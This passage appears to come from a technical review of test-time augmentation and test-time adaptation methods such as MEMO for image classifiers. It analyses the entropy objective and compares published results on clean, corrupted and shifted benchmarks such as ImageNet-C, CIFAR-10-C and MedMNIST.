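This happens when most of the copy's remaining probability is on classes with a lower average probability than b. The condition correctly predicted the direction of the push for all 279 dissenting copies tested.

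They also constructed a case with three copies and four classes in which one step lowered the marginal entropy from 1.071359 to 1.069901 but raised disagreement from 0.370935 to 0.371380. The changes are tiny, but they show that lowering marginal entropy doesn't always bring the copies' predictions closer together. They acknowledge that driving marginal entropy to zero would eliminate disagreement, because neither term in the decomposition can be negative, but a single step usually ends far from zero.

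### Proposition 2.1 and the averaged answer

Farina and colleagues argue that minimising marginal entropy tends to strengthen whichever class already leads the average, and so rarely changes the averaged answer. Their Proposition 2.1 states conditions under which it cannot change. Let ĉ be the top class of the average before the update, and let δ_i be the amount by which the update lowers the probability of ĉ on copy i. The top class stays the same if the update drives the marginal entropy to its minimum and

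p̄(ĉ) > (1/B) Σ_i δ_i.

This follows because, at the minimum, one class has an average probability of one and the others have zero. By the inequality, ĉ still has nonzero probability after the update, so it must be the class with probability one.

This is a weak guarantee. The right-hand side of the inequality is the total fall in the average probability of ĉ, so the condition only requires its final value to be above zero. A softmax with finite logits always satisfies this condition, but it also never reaches an entropy of exactly zero. If the entropy is only close to zero, ĉ could have a tiny probability and another class almost all the rest. The proposition therefore doesn't rule out that the answer changes after the single step that MEMO and prompt tuning usually take.

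The top class can change before the loss reaches its minimum. Suppose there are five copies, and the model is certain of cat on two and gives dog a probability of 0.6 and fox 0.4 on each of the other three. The averages are 0.40 for cat, 0.36 for dog and 0.24 for fox. The two certain copies contribute nothing to the gradient, which moves probability from fox to dog on the other three. Dog overtakes cat in the average once its probability on those three copies passes two thirds. One small step would not get that far, since the initial gradient towards dog is only about 0.02 on each copy.

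Farina and colleagues provide better evidence by checking this directly. They ran prompt tuning on CLIP and compared the top class of the averaged prediction before and after the update, using only the most confident copies.

| Test set | Images with the same averaged answer |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.73% |
| ImageNet-A | 95.55% |
| ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 94.86% |
| ImageNet-R | 96.78% |
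| ImageNet-Sketch | 91.23% |

The update left the averaged answer unchanged on 91 to 97% of images. Some of the changed answers would correct an error and others would introduce one, so accuracy is likely to change by less than the share of changed answers. Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured a net change in accuracy of −0.03 percentage points on ImageNet-A.

These percentages may not apply to MEMO. Prompt tuning uses only the confident copies, which contribute little to the gradient, and leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged. MEMO also keeps the uncertain copies and updates every weight, so it can change the average more.

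### From the copies to the original image

The entropy objective in MEMO doesn't include the original image unless one of the copies happens to be unaltered. The original's prediction changes because it depends on the same weights. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the change in its logits is approximately

Δz(x) ≈ η Σ_j J(x) J(a_j(x))ᵀ f_j,

where f_j is the vector of pushes on copy j, and J contains the derivatives of an image's logits with respect to the weights. The product of the two J matrices describes how much a change in the weights that moves a copy's logits also moves the original's. If the original and the copies respond to the weights in similar ways, the original will tend to move in the same direction as the copies.

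Adaptation could therefore change the answer on the original while hardly changing the averaged answer. Suppose the model gives the original a probability of 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog, while the average over copies is 0.65 for cat. A step that pushes the predictions on the copies towards cat may also change the answer on the original from dog to cat. If the image shows a cat, MEMO has corrected an error, but test-time augmentation would have given the same answer without changing the weights. Some of MEMO's gain over the single-pass prediction may come from transferring the average's answer to the original in this way.

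An experiment without copies fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues took the entropy step on the original image alone, which mostly reinforces the model's current answer. This improved on the single-image batch-norm adjustment by at most 1.1 points across four models and three test sets. With copies, the step can favour a different class from the one the model currently predicts for the original.

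Huang and colleagues' tests of longer optimisation also fit the theory. In prompt tuning, accuracy on the original image rose from 52.0% after one step to 56.1% after twenty, while the running time grew about fifteenfold. The test set appears to be ImageNet-A, where their benchmark gives 52.12% for ordinary prompt tuning. ZERO, which only takes a vote over confident copies, reached 56.08% on ImageNet-A without any update. Twenty steps of tuning therefore added little accuracy beyond what the vote achieved, though the two methods may not have given the same answers.

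Transfer may not account for the whole gain. A small step changes the original's answer only if the model was close to undecided, so adaptation can leave a correct answer unchanged when the average is wrong. In the earlier cat example, the original had a probability of 0.55 for cat, but averaging over three copies gave 0.417 and the wrong answer. The gradient raises the first copy's logit for dog by 0.027 and lowers its logit for cat by the same amount. If the original's logits moved equally far, its probability of cat would fall only to about 0.54. Changing the answer would take a push nearly four times as large. Whether this selectivity helps overall depends on how often the average is right when the original's answer is uncertain.

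A gradient step may also lead to an answer that neither the single-pass nor the averaged prediction gave, and that answer can be right or wrong. Changing the weights can alter the features that the network extracts, and the push on one copy affects the logits of the others. In Sukumar and Thayasiyam's measurements of prompt tuning, the actual change in a logit had the same sign as its push only 61.5% of the time, against 50% by chance.

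Simple transfer cannot explain one of MEMO's results. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, averaging raised the error, whereas MEMO lowered it by much more than the batch-norm adjustment did alone. If MEMO had merely reproduced the averaged answers, its error would have risen too. Error rates alone don't show how often transfer occurs. To measure that, one would have to count how many of the images MEMO corrects were already classified correctly by the unadapted average.

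## Benchmarks on clean test sets

A clean test set comes from the same source as the training images and contains no added corruption. On such sets, averaging usually raises accuracy by one or two percentage points if the network trained on similar crops and flips. More accurate networks tend to gain less. The largest losses are on small medical images, where averaging lowered one network's accuracy by 31.6 points.

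### Ten-crop evaluation

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton cut five patches of 224 by 224 pixels from each 256-by-256-pixel test image, one from each corner and the centre. They added the mirror image of each patch and averaged AlexNet's probabilities over all ten. On ImageNet's 2010 test set, this reduced the error rate from 39.0% to 37.5%. The top-5 error rate, the share of images whose correct label is not among the model's five most probable classes, fell from 18.3% to 17.0%. They had trained AlexNet on random patches of the same size and their mirror images, so the ten copies resembled its training data.

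Later networks gained about as much. In a collection of published ImageNet results by Li and colleagues, ten-crop averaging raised the accuracy of four DenseNets, convolutional networks with 121 to 264 layers, by 1.1 to 1.7 points. The 121-layer network improved from 74.98% to 76.39% but needed ten passes per image. The 201-layer network reached 77.42% in a single pass, so a larger model was the better use of computation in this case.

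### Averaging and MEMO on CIFAR-10

To compare averaging with adaptation on clean images, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-26, a 26-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the original test set and the newly collected CIFAR-10.1. They also tried MEMO with the two alternative objectives described earlier.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10.1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass prediction | 9.2% | 18.4% |
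| Averaged prediction | 7.3% | 14.8% |
| MEMO | 7.3% | 14.7% |
| MEMO with mean entropy | 7.6% | 14.7% |
| MEMO with pairwise cross-entropy | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Averaging removed about a fifth of the errors on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. MEMO's gradient step gave no further improvement on CIFAR-10 and improved CIFAR-10.1 by only 0.1 points, or about two of its roughly 2,000 images. Both alternative objectives did slightly worse than plain averaging on CIFAR-10. Averaging therefore provides nearly all of the benefit on these sets without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is competitive here and suggest that adaptation is more useful when the distribution shift is larger.

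They also quote results for test-time training, an earlier adaptation method. It trains a network to predict an image's rotation as well as its class, then updates the network on the rotation task for each test image. The update reduced the error from 8.1% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10.1. Averaging predictions from the ordinarily trained network gave lower final error rates on both sets.

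Adaptation also helped little on ImageNet-V2, roughly the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10.1. *Tempora* (2026) tested methods that keep updating a model as new test images arrive. ResNet-50 classified 63.2% of the images correctly without adaptation, and no method improved on that. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, reached 75.5% without adaptation. The best method matched that to one decimal place, and the worst lowered it by about three points.

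### Thirty copies or 128

Shanmugam and colleagues tested averaging on ten combinations of network and dataset. Four paired ImageNet with networks trained on it using horizontal flips and random crops. Another four paired Flowers-102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, with the same networks after retraining only their last layer. The other two paired small convolutional networks with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, and STL-10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels.

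Shanmugam and colleagues' standard set contains the 30 flips, crops and slight zooms described earlier. Their expanded set of 128 copies adds changes such as blur, shearing, brightness and contrast. To make it, they applied eight alterations once and twelve others at ten strengths each, without combining them. They averaged logits for both sets. They also learned weights for the copies from labelled images in half of each test set and used the other half for evaluation.

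| Dataset | Network | Single pass | Average of 30 copies | Learned weights, 30 copies | Gain from averaging 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 71.38% | 72.69% | 72.43% | +0.66 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 69.66% | 72.45% | 72.79% | +1.34 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.37% | 71.02% | 71.06% | +0.49 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.78% | 76.91% | 76.75% | +0.34 |
| Flowers-102 | MobileNetV2 | 90.28% | 90.47% | 92.62% | +0.20 |
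| Flowers-102 | InceptionV3 | 89.28% | 90.07% | 91.16% | +0.03 |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet-18 | 89.78% | 90.21% | 91.02% | +0.27 |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet-50 | 91.72% | 91.96% | 92.02% | +0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7-layer network | 74.15% | 75.48% | 75.92% | −0.96 |
| STL-10 | 5-layer network | 77.92% | 78.58% | 78.52% | +0.98 |

Averaging the 30 copies raised accuracy in all ten cases. The gains on ImageNet ranged from 1.1 to 2.8 points, while some gains on Flowers-102 were about as small as the variation between random subsamples of the test set. InceptionV3's gain of 2.8 points may be unusual. The model was designed for images of 299 by 299 pixels, but the originals measured 256 by 256, which may have weakened the single-pass prediction.

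The 128 copies took over four times as much computation and gave smaller gains on eight of the ten combinations. On CIFAR-100, averaging them lowered accuracy by almost a point. The choice of alterations evidently matters more than the number of copies. The networks had trained only with flips and crops, so copies altered in other ways can still help, but on ImageNet they reduced the benefit of the flipped and cropped copies.

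Averaging over a few well-chosen copies can be nearly as accurate as averaging over many. Shanmugam and colleagues also tried greedy policy search, which uses labelled images to select copies one at a time. With three copies from the standard set, ResNet-50 reached 76.73% on ImageNet, compared with 76.91% for all 30. But the same method lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy on Flowers-102 to two points below that of a single pass.

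With the expanded set, using the most confident copy for each class (the one with the highest logit) reduced accuracy from 74.37% to 63.90% on CIFAR-100 and by three to four points on ImageNet. Shanmugam and colleagues attribute this to miscalibration, meaning that a network's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

Li and colleagues include this study in their collection, but the accuracies they list for 30 copies are those of the original images. Their table therefore does not show the gain from averaging.

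### The answers that averaging spoils

For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Shanmugam and colleagues found that a little over a third of the predicted labels changed by the standard set of augmentations became wrong. If that share excludes changes from one wrong label to another, the net accuracy gain of 1.65 points implies that averaging corrected the labels of about 3.5% of the images and introduced errors in just under 2%.

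Crops favour smaller and off-centre objects, so averaging may change "table lamp" to "lamp shade" when the picture shows both. This counts as a correction if the annotators chose "lamp shade" and as a new error if they chose "table lamp". ImageNet accuracy therefore partly measures how well the crops match the annotators' habits.

Flowers-102 has no such overlapping labels, but the effect still varied by class. ResNet-50 was equally accurate on primulas and sword lilies, yet averaging helped only on the primulas. Shanmugam and colleagues observed that the primula photographs were more alike in texture, scale and colour. They suggest that flips and crops don't cover the greater variety among sword lilies.

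### What learned weights add

Shanmugam and colleagues tried two ways of weighting the copies. One gives each copy a single weight, and the other gives it a separate weight for every class. They used a small validation set to choose between the two, selecting single weights on ImageNet, where only 25 labelled images per class were available, and class-specific weights on Flowers-102.

On ImageNet, learned weights were no better than a plain average of the 30 copies. The differences for the four networks ranged from −0.26 to +0.34 points and averaged close to zero. The weights do show that the copies with a 10% zoom were unhelpful, because every network's weighting excluded them.

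Weighting helped more with the 128 copies, where there were more bad ones to remove. For ResNet-50, only 37 of them received a non-zero weight. Copies with blur, crops or small shifts received high weights, while those with changed contrast, changed brightness or shearing received none. Weighting improved on the plain average of the 128 copies by 0.2 to 0.8 points on ImageNet, but none of the four networks did better with it than with a plain average of the 30 standard copies.

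The largest improvements were on Flowers-102, where learned weights beat the plain average of 30 copies by up to 2.15 points. Part of this gain may come from class-specific weights making the model favour some classes over others, rather than from better use of the copies. Even if all the copies had identical logits, the weighted sum would multiply each class's logit by its own learned factor. Weights learned from labelled images could therefore correct a bias towards certain flowers without any augmentation. Fitting one factor per class to the original images' logits would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

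Shanmugam and colleagues argue that test-time augmentation can let a small network replace a larger one. When predictions were averaged with learned weights, MobileNetV2 beat a single pass through ResNet-50 on Flowers-102, by 92.62% to 91.72%. With a plain average, no smaller network beat ResNet-50 on Flowers-102 or ImageNet. On ImageNet, 30 passes through ResNet-18 gave 71.02%, well below the 75.78% from one pass through ResNet-50.

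### Apparent object size

Some of the gain from crops may come from showing objects at a size closer to that seen in training. Networks often train on random regions that cover 8% to 100% of an image, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. At test time, the usual procedure shrinks the whole image until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that this makes the same object look smaller at test time than during training.

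Let σ be the side length of the random training region as a fraction of the image's side. For a square image, the ratio of the object's size at test time to its size in training is

σ × 256/224.

The training procedure draws the region's area, σ², uniformly between 0.08 and 1, which makes the average of σ about 0.71. Multiplying this by 256/224 gives an average ratio of roughly 0.8, so objects are about a fifth smaller at test time than in training.

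Touvron and colleagues corrected this by enlarging the test image without cropping more of it away. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% at that resolution, 78.0% at 256 and 78.4% at 288, then declined at larger sizes. The 1.4-point gain is about as large as the gain from ten crops, but it takes one pass with about 65% more computation, while ten crops take ten times the computation of a single crop.

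They then trained the network on crops of a fixed size, which don't enlarge objects at random. Increasing the test resolution from 224 to 256 pixels now added only 0.6 points, and increasing it to 384 lost 2.9. With random-size training crops, the same changes had added 1.0 and 0.7 points. The comparison supports their explanation that the mismatch in object size causes most of the effect. As another remedy, *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) raises the minimum area of the training crops from 8% to 30%, which brings the average closer to the area used in testing.

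Object size matters for some kinds of augmentation but not others. AlexNet's ten patches all came from the same 256-pixel image, so objects were no larger in the corner patches than in the central one, and a better match to the object sizes seen in training can't explain a gain over the central patch alone. Random crops enlarged to full size do change object size, and can reproduce the sizes seen in training. If averaging over such crops beats a single standard view, a fair comparison should include one pass at a higher resolution, to check whether object size explains the gain.

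Size matching is probably a minor factor for the 30 copies used by Shanmugam and colleagues. A 10% zoom brings objects closer to their training size, but the weights learned on ImageNet excluded it. Zooming at a fixed number of pixels also cuts off the edges of the picture, whereas raising the resolution does not. Crops away from the centre are also at a disadvantage because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) points out that the standard central crop already exploits this bias.

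Touvron and colleagues also tested averaging after correcting the size mismatch. They retrained the last layers of ResNet-50 for larger test images, which raised its accuracy to 79.0%. Averaging its predictions at two resolutions, 384 and 352 pixels, raised it to 79.5%. For PNASNet-5-Large, a more accurate network, averaging over ten crops added only 0.2 points to the 83.7% from a single view. The gain could be smaller because of the better resolution, the stronger network or both.

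### Newer networks

Li and colleagues offer the broadest recent comparison, of 34 ImageNet networks, but they average over crops of the network's internal features instead of crops of the image. Most of a convolutional network converts the image into a grid of features, and a small final part turns the grid into logits. Their method, StableTTA-II, runs the large part once. It then applies the final part to the full grid, the grid without its top and bottom edges, and the grid without its left and right edges, and averages the three sets of logits to get the answer.

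| Network | Single pass | Average over feature crops | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 71.54% | +1.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 77.46% | +1.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.43% | 75.98% | +1.55 |
| ResNeXt-101, 32x8d version | 79.31% | 80.48% | +1.17 |
| ResNeXt-101, 64x4d version | 83.25% | 83.11% | −0.14 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.38% | 83.06% | −0.32 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.52% | 82.57% | +0.05 |
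| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.41% | 84.52% | +0.11 |

Older networks gain about as much as they do from ten image crops, with almost no extra computation. The four ConvNeXt models, whose 2022 design is the newest in the comparison, gained at most 0.15 points. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Among four versions of MNASNet, a family of networks for mobile phones, the smallest and the second largest gained 1.9 and 1.6 points, while the other two gained 0.3 and 0.2. Differences in training may matter more, since some of the networks use newer training recipes.

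These results don't establish how much newer networks gain from ordinary test-time augmentation. Feature crops contain information from beyond their borders, because the network has already processed the whole image. The method has no equivalent of flips or colour changes. Li and colleagues also tailored the crop settings to each architecture, and using random feature crops gave lower accuracy than the unmodified network.

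The same paper reports larger gains for StableTTA-I, but this method uses more than one test image. It processes ImageNet's validation images in class order, in batches of 16, so on average 92% of the images in a batch share a class. It then mixes images from the same batch to make its copies. This may suit bursts of photographs or video, but it gives the model information that a single test image doesn't contain.

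### Small medical images

Medeiros tested four models on three sets of 28-by-28-pixel medical images from the MedMNIST collection. PathMNIST has images of colorectal tissue, DermaMNIST has images of skin lesions, and BloodMNIST has images of blood cells. The two simple models were logistic regression on the pixels and a two-layer network without convolutions. The other two were a small convolutional network and ResNet-18. Medeiros trained all four from scratch on unaltered images.

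Medeiros varied the number of copies from 1 to 100. The main results are based on the average over 50 copies, excluding the original. The copies were made with flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, colour changes and blur.

| Model | PathMNIST | DermaMNIST | BloodMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3% → 46.0% | 67.3% → 66.9% | 74.7% → 67.1% |
| Two-layer network | 50.4% → 49.9% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 79.5% → 70.7% |
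| Small convolutional network | 88.1% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 73.2% | 94.5% → 79.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 55.4% | 74.2% → 75.8% | 95.7% → 85.7% |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, although the two-layer network's accuracy on DermaMNIST fell by only about 0.1 points. The one improvement, 1.6 points for ResNet-18 on DermaMNIST, is about 32 of 2,005 test images, and Medeiros gives no error bars. About two thirds of the images in that dataset show ordinary moles. The simple models did little better than always answering "ordinary mole", so averaging had little room to lower their accuracy.

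As with the colorectal images, most of the loss came from replacing the original image. On BloodMNIST, ResNet-18 lost 21.1 points with one altered copy, 9.2 with ten and 10.0 with fifty. Averaging ten copies recovered more than half of the loss, and fifty did no better, but the average was always worse than the prediction on the original.

Batch normalisation can't explain all the losses. Neither of the simple models uses it, yet they lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on BloodMNIST, not much less than ResNet-18. A more general explanation is that none of the models had learned to handle altered images. Logistic regression assigns a weight to each pixel position, so even a flip can change its prediction.

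Low resolution may have worsened the results. Rotating or enlarging an image blurs fine detail because the program calculates new pixel values from neighbouring ones, and a 28-pixel image has little detail to begin with. On BloodMNIST, averaging 25 copies gave ResNet-18 an accuracy of 90.1% with only colour changes and blur, 88.1% with only flips, rotations and crops, and 85.4% with both kinds together. Medeiros did not test flips separately, which would be a useful control because a blood cell under a microscope has no natural left or right and flipping loses no detail.

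Averaging reduced errors on CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images, so small images alone don't make it fail. For that test, Zhang and colleagues used AugMix copies, which blend the altered image with the original. Medeiros used copies without this blending, and the models had never trained on anything like them.

In Medeiros's follow-up, adding the original to the average again helped most when there were few copies. For ResNet-18 on BloodMNIST, it reduced the loss from 21.1 points to 2.6 with one altered copy, but only from 9.2 to 7.2 with ten. When only two predictions are averaged, the more confident one usually determines the answer, and the model was probably more confident on the familiar original. Giving the original a larger fixed weight would preserve its influence as the number of copies grows.

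Medeiros recommends testing test-time augmentation on a validation set before using it. The results support that advice, but the images were very small and the models were trained without augmentation, so the results don't show that averaging generally harms medical image classification.

### Copies from an image generator

Bai and colleagues tried to make more varied copies with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Their method, 1S-DAug, first rotates, stretches or otherwise distorts the image, then adds noise. The diffusion model removes the noise using the original image as a guide, so the result should show the same kind of object in a different pose or setting.

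1S-DAug was tested on few-shot classification, in which a model has to distinguish new classes after seeing only a few labelled examples. In the main test, each task has five classes and one labelled example per class. A network converts every image to a list of numbers called features, and the model picks the class whose example has features most similar to the test image's. 1S-DAug averages the features of the original image and its altered copies, with half of the total weight on the original. It can do this for the test image, the labelled examples or both.

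The distinction matters because only copies of the test image count as test-time augmentation in the usual sense. On miniImageNet, a small selection of ImageNet classes, a standard few-shot model called ProtoNet gave these accuracies:

| Labelled examples | Test image without copies | Test image with three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Without copies | 60.01% | 60.31% |
| With three copies | 61.82% | 64.94% |

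Averaging over altered copies of only the test image added 0.3 points, less than the margin of error of about 0.7. Doing this for only the labelled examples added 1.8, and doing it for both added 4.9. Most of the benefit therefore depends on altering the labelled examples, which an ordinary classifier doesn't use at test time. Bai and colleagues suggest that averaging only the test image or only the examples creates a mismatch between their features.

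The generated copies were much better than conventional ones. With FEAT, another few-shot model, adding one generated copy of each test image and each example raised accuracy from 63.31% to 67.08%, while conventional copies made with rotations, distortions and colour changes lowered it to 57.89%. Using a second real photograph of the same class instead of a generated copy gave 77.99%, although finding one for the test image requires knowing the correct answer. The large gap between generated copies and real photographs suggests that a generated copy provides much less new information than another photograph.

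Part of the gain may come from the diffusion model's earlier training, because Bai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on a vast collection of captioned images. Generating a copy took 0.92 seconds at a noise level close to the one in the main experiments, or 0.23 seconds with a faster procedure.

Copies of the test image alone did help in a different task. Bai and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether a particular object was present. They then took a vote over its answers for the original and lightly altered copies. On 3,000 questions, accuracy rose from 78.83% with the original alone to 79.57% with two added copies and 81.13% with four.

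## Benchmarks under corruption and other shifts

Averaging provided nearly all of MEMO's benefit on clean test sets, but the results vary more under distribution shift. In the main published comparison, averaging lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A but raised it on ImageNet-C for all four networks tested. MEMO improved on the single-pass prediction everywhere and beat averaging on every set except ImageNet-A, where averaging did better on four of six networks.

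### Single pass, averaging and MEMO

Zhang and colleagues published these results in 2021 and 2022. They used AugMix copies for both averaging and MEMO. Two of their ResNet-50 networks were trained to be more robust, one on images heavily distorted by DeepAugment and AugMix, and the other on mixtures of different training images (moment exchange and CutMix). RVT*-small is a vision transformer designed for robustness.

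Each cell lists results for single-pass prediction, averaged prediction and MEMO, in that order. ImageNet-C figures are mCE and the rest are error rates in percent, so lower is better throughout.

| Network | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | 22.5 / 19.9 / 19.6 | – | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | – | 76.7 / 77.9 / 69.9 | 63.9 / 61.3 / 58.8 | 100.0 / 98.4 / 99.1 |
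| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | – | 53.6 / 55.2 / 49.8 | 53.2 / 51.0 / 49.2 | 96.1 / 93.5 / 94.8 |
| ResNet-50, moment exchange and CutMix | – | 74.8 / 75.7 / 69.1 | 64.5 / 62.7 / 59.4 | 91.9 / 89.5 / 89.0 |
| RVT*-small | – | 49.4 / 53.0 / 40.6 | 52.3 / 49.0 / 43.8 | 73.9 / 68.9 / 69.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | – | – | – | 90.0 / 83.2 / 84.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram images | – | – | – | 54.9 / 49.1 / 43.2 |

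On CIFAR-10-C, averaging reduced error by 2.6 points, and MEMO reduced it by only 0.3 more. On ImageNet-C, averaging raised mean corruption error (mCE) by 0.9 to 3.6 points, while MEMO lowered it by 3.8 to 8.8. Both methods reduced error on ImageNet-R, averaging by 1.8 to 3.3 points and MEMO by 4.0 to 8.5. For the network trained with moment exchange and CutMix, the paper reports MEMO's gain on ImageNet-R as 3.3 points, but the gain calculated from the raw error rates is 5.1.

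The paper gives no error bars. ImageNet-R is large enough to keep the sampling error in each rate below 0.3 points, which is unlikely to explain MEMO's lead there. The 0.3-point lead on CIFAR-10-C is less certain, since it could change with another training run or another draw of copies. MEMO's results also include the batch-norm adjustment on every ImageNet network except the one pretrained on Instagram images.

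On ImageNet-C, averaging raised the mean corruption error (mCE) of the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6 to 55.2. This is a counterexample to the claim in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) that test-time augmentation further improves the corruption robustness of models that rely only on training-time methods.

### Which corruptions averaging helps with

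CIFAR-10-C's average hides large differences between corruptions. These are the error rates at the highest severity, ordered by the effect of averaging:

| Corruption | Single pass | Averaged | MEMO | Change from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 50.3% | 42.9% | 43.3% | −7.4 |
| JPEG compression | 28.3% | 21.7% | 21.7% | −6.6 |
| Shot noise | 44.8% | 39.6% | 39.8% | −5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 48.4% | 43.4% | 43.5% | −5.0 |
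| Fog | 28.0% | 23.3% | 22.8% | −4.7 |
| Frost | 33.1% | 28.5% | 28.3% | −4.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.6% | 21.7% | 21.1% | −3.9 |
| Glass blur | 47.7% | 44.7% | 44.4% | −3.0 |
| Snow | 24.1% | 21.4% | 20.9% | −2.7 |
| Brightness | 14.1% | 12.1% | 11.9% | −2.0 |
| Pixelation | 43.7% | 43.2% | 42.8% | −0.5 |
| Motion blur | 24.5% | 26.3% | 25.1% | +1.8 |
| Zoom blur | 24.1% | 26.3% | 25.0% | +2.2 |
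| Contrast | 29.7% | 32.9% | 28.3% | +3.2 |
| Defocus blur | 24.1% | 28.3% | 26.4% | +4.2 |

Averaging helped most with noise and JPEG compression, and did harm under reduced contrast and three of the four kinds of blur. It raised the error in nine of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, all of which involved reduced contrast or one of those three blurs at the third severity level or higher.

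One possible explanation is that AugMix softens the image, because the versions it blends don't line up exactly. Softening could suppress noise and compression artefacts, but it would remove still more detail from a blurred or low-contrast image. Glass blur may be an exception because it shuffles neighbouring pixels and leaves a jagged texture that softening could smooth out. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the cause. Averaging the predictions for each image and its mirror image would be a simple test, because mirroring doesn't soften the image. If that also raised the error under defocus blur, the explanation would be wrong.

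It is also unclear why averaging helps on CIFAR-10-C but hurts on ImageNet-C. Both sets contain the same 15 types of corruption, but the image size, the networks and their training all differ, and mCE weights the corruptions differently from a plain average. A lack of training on AugMix copies can't be the whole reason, because averaging also hurt the network trained with AugMix. But that network was trained only on AugMix copies of clean images, so copies of corrupted images may still have been unfamiliar.

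### When the copies add information

For averaging to change an answer, the model must answer differently on at least one copy. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, prove a condition for this. Let γ be the margin, the difference between the two highest logits on the original image, and let Δ be the vector of changes in the logits when the image is altered. The alteration can change the answer only if

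γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

The smallest change that closes a margin of γ lowers the top logit by γ/2 and raises its rival by γ/2, a change of length γ/√2. For a margin of 3, that length is about 2.12, so if no copy moves the logits by more than 2, every copy receives the original answer, and so does the average. Averaging can therefore correct or spoil an answer only where the margin is small compared with the effect of the alterations.

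Kalita and Singh altered each image in six mild ways, such as a small rotation or a slight blur, and scored how stable the model's answer and confidence were. On clean images, this score detected errors less well than the model's confidence on the original image. Under CIFAR-10-C's noise corruptions, it detected errors better than the margin did, and its advantage grew with the model's overconfidence.

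This fits the large gains from averaging under noise, since copies are most useful when the prediction on the original is misleadingly confident. The evidence is indirect, because Kalita and Singh used the copies to judge the original answer, not to replace it. The advantage also did not carry over to types of shift they had not used to fit the detector.

### Does a larger shift favour adaptation?

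The CIFAR-10-C results partly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that adaptation helps more under larger shifts. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, MEMO's lead over averaging grows steadily from 0.1 points at the lowest severity to 0.7 at the highest. Averaging's gain over the single-pass prediction stays between 2.3 and 3.0 points at all five severity levels.

MEMO's lead over averaging depends heavily on the type of corruption, which these averages don't show. At the highest severity, over 80% of the lead comes from the four corruptions on which averaging does harm. Noise causes some of the highest error rates, yet averaging is as good as MEMO or slightly better on all three types of noise at every severity. Zhang and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that MEMO consistently beats averaging across all corruption types.

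Using averaging only for the 11 corruptions where it helped at the highest severity, and the single-pass prediction for the other four, would have given a mean error of 29.7%, the same as MEMO's. MEMO's lead over averaging at this severity is therefore about as large as the losses that averaging causes on those four corruptions. This selective approach isn't practical, because it needs labels to identify the corruptions where averaging helps.

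Predicting on the original image avoids only some of those losses. At the highest severity, MEMO's error was 2.3 points above the single-pass error under defocus blur, 0.9 under zoom blur and 0.6 under motion blur. This fits the earlier explanation that the gradient step transfers the averaged answer to the original, even when the average is wrong.

The choice of copies also affected error on CIFAR-10-C more than the gradient step did. When Zhang and colleagues gave MEMO ordinary crops and flips instead of AugMix copies, its error rose from 19.6% to 20.2%. Averaging predictions over AugMix copies without the gradient step gave an error of 19.9%. Test-time training, the earlier method based on predicting rotations, had an error of 21.5%.

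MEMO's lead over averaging is much larger on ImageNet-C, at 5.4 to 12.4 points of mCE, and on ImageNet-R, at 1.8 to 5.2 points of error. ImageNet-A doesn't fit the proposed rule, because averaging usually beats MEMO there even though the unmodified networks misclassify between 55% and 100% of the images. A large fall in accuracy is therefore not enough to predict that adaptation will be the better choice.

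Methods that adapt to many images at once may work better when those images have something in common. Tent, for example, adjusts a model's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predictions on batches of test images. When its updates accumulated over the test set, it reduced ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C to 54.4, compared with 69.9 for MEMO. But on ImageNet-A, it raised RVT*-small's error from 73.9% to 82.1%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a batch of corrupted images provides information about the corruption, whereas ImageNet-A's photographs have little in common except being difficult to classify.

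### ImageNet-A and the choice of crop

Averaging beat MEMO four times on ImageNet-A, by only 0.7 to 1.3 points. MEMO's narrower win, with moment exchange and CutMix, was by 0.5 points. On a test set this size, an error rate near 70% has a standard error of about half a point. The difference between two methods tested on the same images can usually be estimated more precisely, but calculating its standard error requires knowing how often their predictions differed, which the paper doesn't report.

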